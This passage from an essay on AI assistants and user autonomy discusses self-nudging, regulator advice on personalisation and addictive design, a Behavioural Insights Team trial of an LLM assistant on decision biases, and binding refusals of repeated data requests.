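Users can also nudge themselves. Someone might tell an assistant to remind them at six, never after nine, and never about their weight. The philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig call this self-nudging: people design their own surroundings to help them do what they intend. Most objections to nudging are much weaker here, because the user knows why the message arrives, having asked for it, and can change it if it stops suiting them.

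In *Hyperpersonalisation* (2025), the Dutch financial regulator AFM similarly advises firms to let customers of banking and investment apps decide, at any time and for each application, whether they want a personalised presentation. A walking assistant that followed this advice could let a user keep calendar-based timing but turn off learned wording.

Domínguez de Olazábal reasonably objects that relying on controls like these leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. Companies made cookies hard to refuse, and they could make off switches hard to use. She would prefer a law requiring addictive features to be off by default. The Commission considered this and rejected it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features.

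Defaults matter here, as they did with Edna's pension, because most people will keep whatever setting they are given. Learned wording is better off by default, because a user who never looks at the settings hasn't agreed to a record of their weak points. Anyone who wants the feature can turn it on after reading one sentence about what it does.

### Prompts that teach

Reminders work only as long as they keep arriving. Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build a skill that people can use on their own. An assistant that tells a user to walk at six could instead teach them to tie the walk to something they already do, such as taking off their work shoes, and then stop the reminders.

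*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as the British government's nudge unit. The results cover 3,793 British and American adults, who worked through invented scenarios designed to bring out well-known biases. One group had no AI. A second could click for help from Pip, an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini Flash, and a third had to consult Pip before answering. A fourth also had to consult Pip, but in a version told to help people reflect instead of giving them the answer.

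The version of Pip that gave answers reduced three of the four biases. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available for free. Without AI, those who had paid a large nonrefundable fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid a small one. With Pip's answers, the difference was 16 points. In another scenario, a taxi driver chose the more reliable of two routes but arrived late through bad luck. The late arrival raised the share of people who would switch to the less reliable route by 32 points without AI and by 10 points with Pip's answers.

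The reflective version had no significant effect on the hotel decision, and it helped significantly less than the answers did on the taxi routes. It did seem to make people's moral judgements more consistent. Among those who first considered switching a runaway train onto a track with one person on it, and then pushing a man off a bridge to stop a train, the reflective group's two answers differed less.

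Help from an assistant can also backfire. The fourth bias involved a decoy, a poor magazine subscription offered only to make an expensive one look good. The decoy affected people who got Pip's answers but had no effect on those without AI. In BIT's own testing, Pip could identify the decoy and explain that it pushes people towards the expensive subscription, yet still recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

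BIT then took Pip away and gave everyone two new decisions of the same kinds, about gym classes and a cinema ticket. The groups showed no significant differences, so neither version had taught people anything that lasted even a few minutes. This is a harsh test of a boost, since Pip was helping with particular questions and wasn't designed as a lesson. Another serious weakness is that only 65 percent of the reflective group finished, against 94 percent of those without AI, and the people who gave up may have been the ones who most disliked being asked to reflect. A company's users could also avoid the reflective prompts by closing the app.

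### Refusals and rewards

A binding refusal demands less of users than learning a skill does. If an assistant can't repeat a request after the user says no, a company can't get access to someone's email by asking until they give in. Some people who would have liked to connect their email will miss out, but they can still raise it themselves. The proposed blacklist in the Digital Fairness Act would give companies a legal reason to make refusals binding. Doing so takes little engineering work, because the assistant only has to keep a list of requests it may not repeat.

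A more ambitious approach is to change what the system learns from. A company could reward its assistant for prompts that users still endorse weeks later, and check those answers against what the users first asked for. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations, such as those by Carroll and colleagues, which can't show how many real users would answer or how honestly.

The AFM already asks for part of this. It wants firms to monitor how personalisation affects customers, including side effects the algorithm doesn't measure, and never to put commercial interests ahead of the customer's when setting the algorithm's objectives. A learning assistant's objective is its reward. A regulator would struggle to judge millions of private messages, but it could ask a company which number its system is built to increase.
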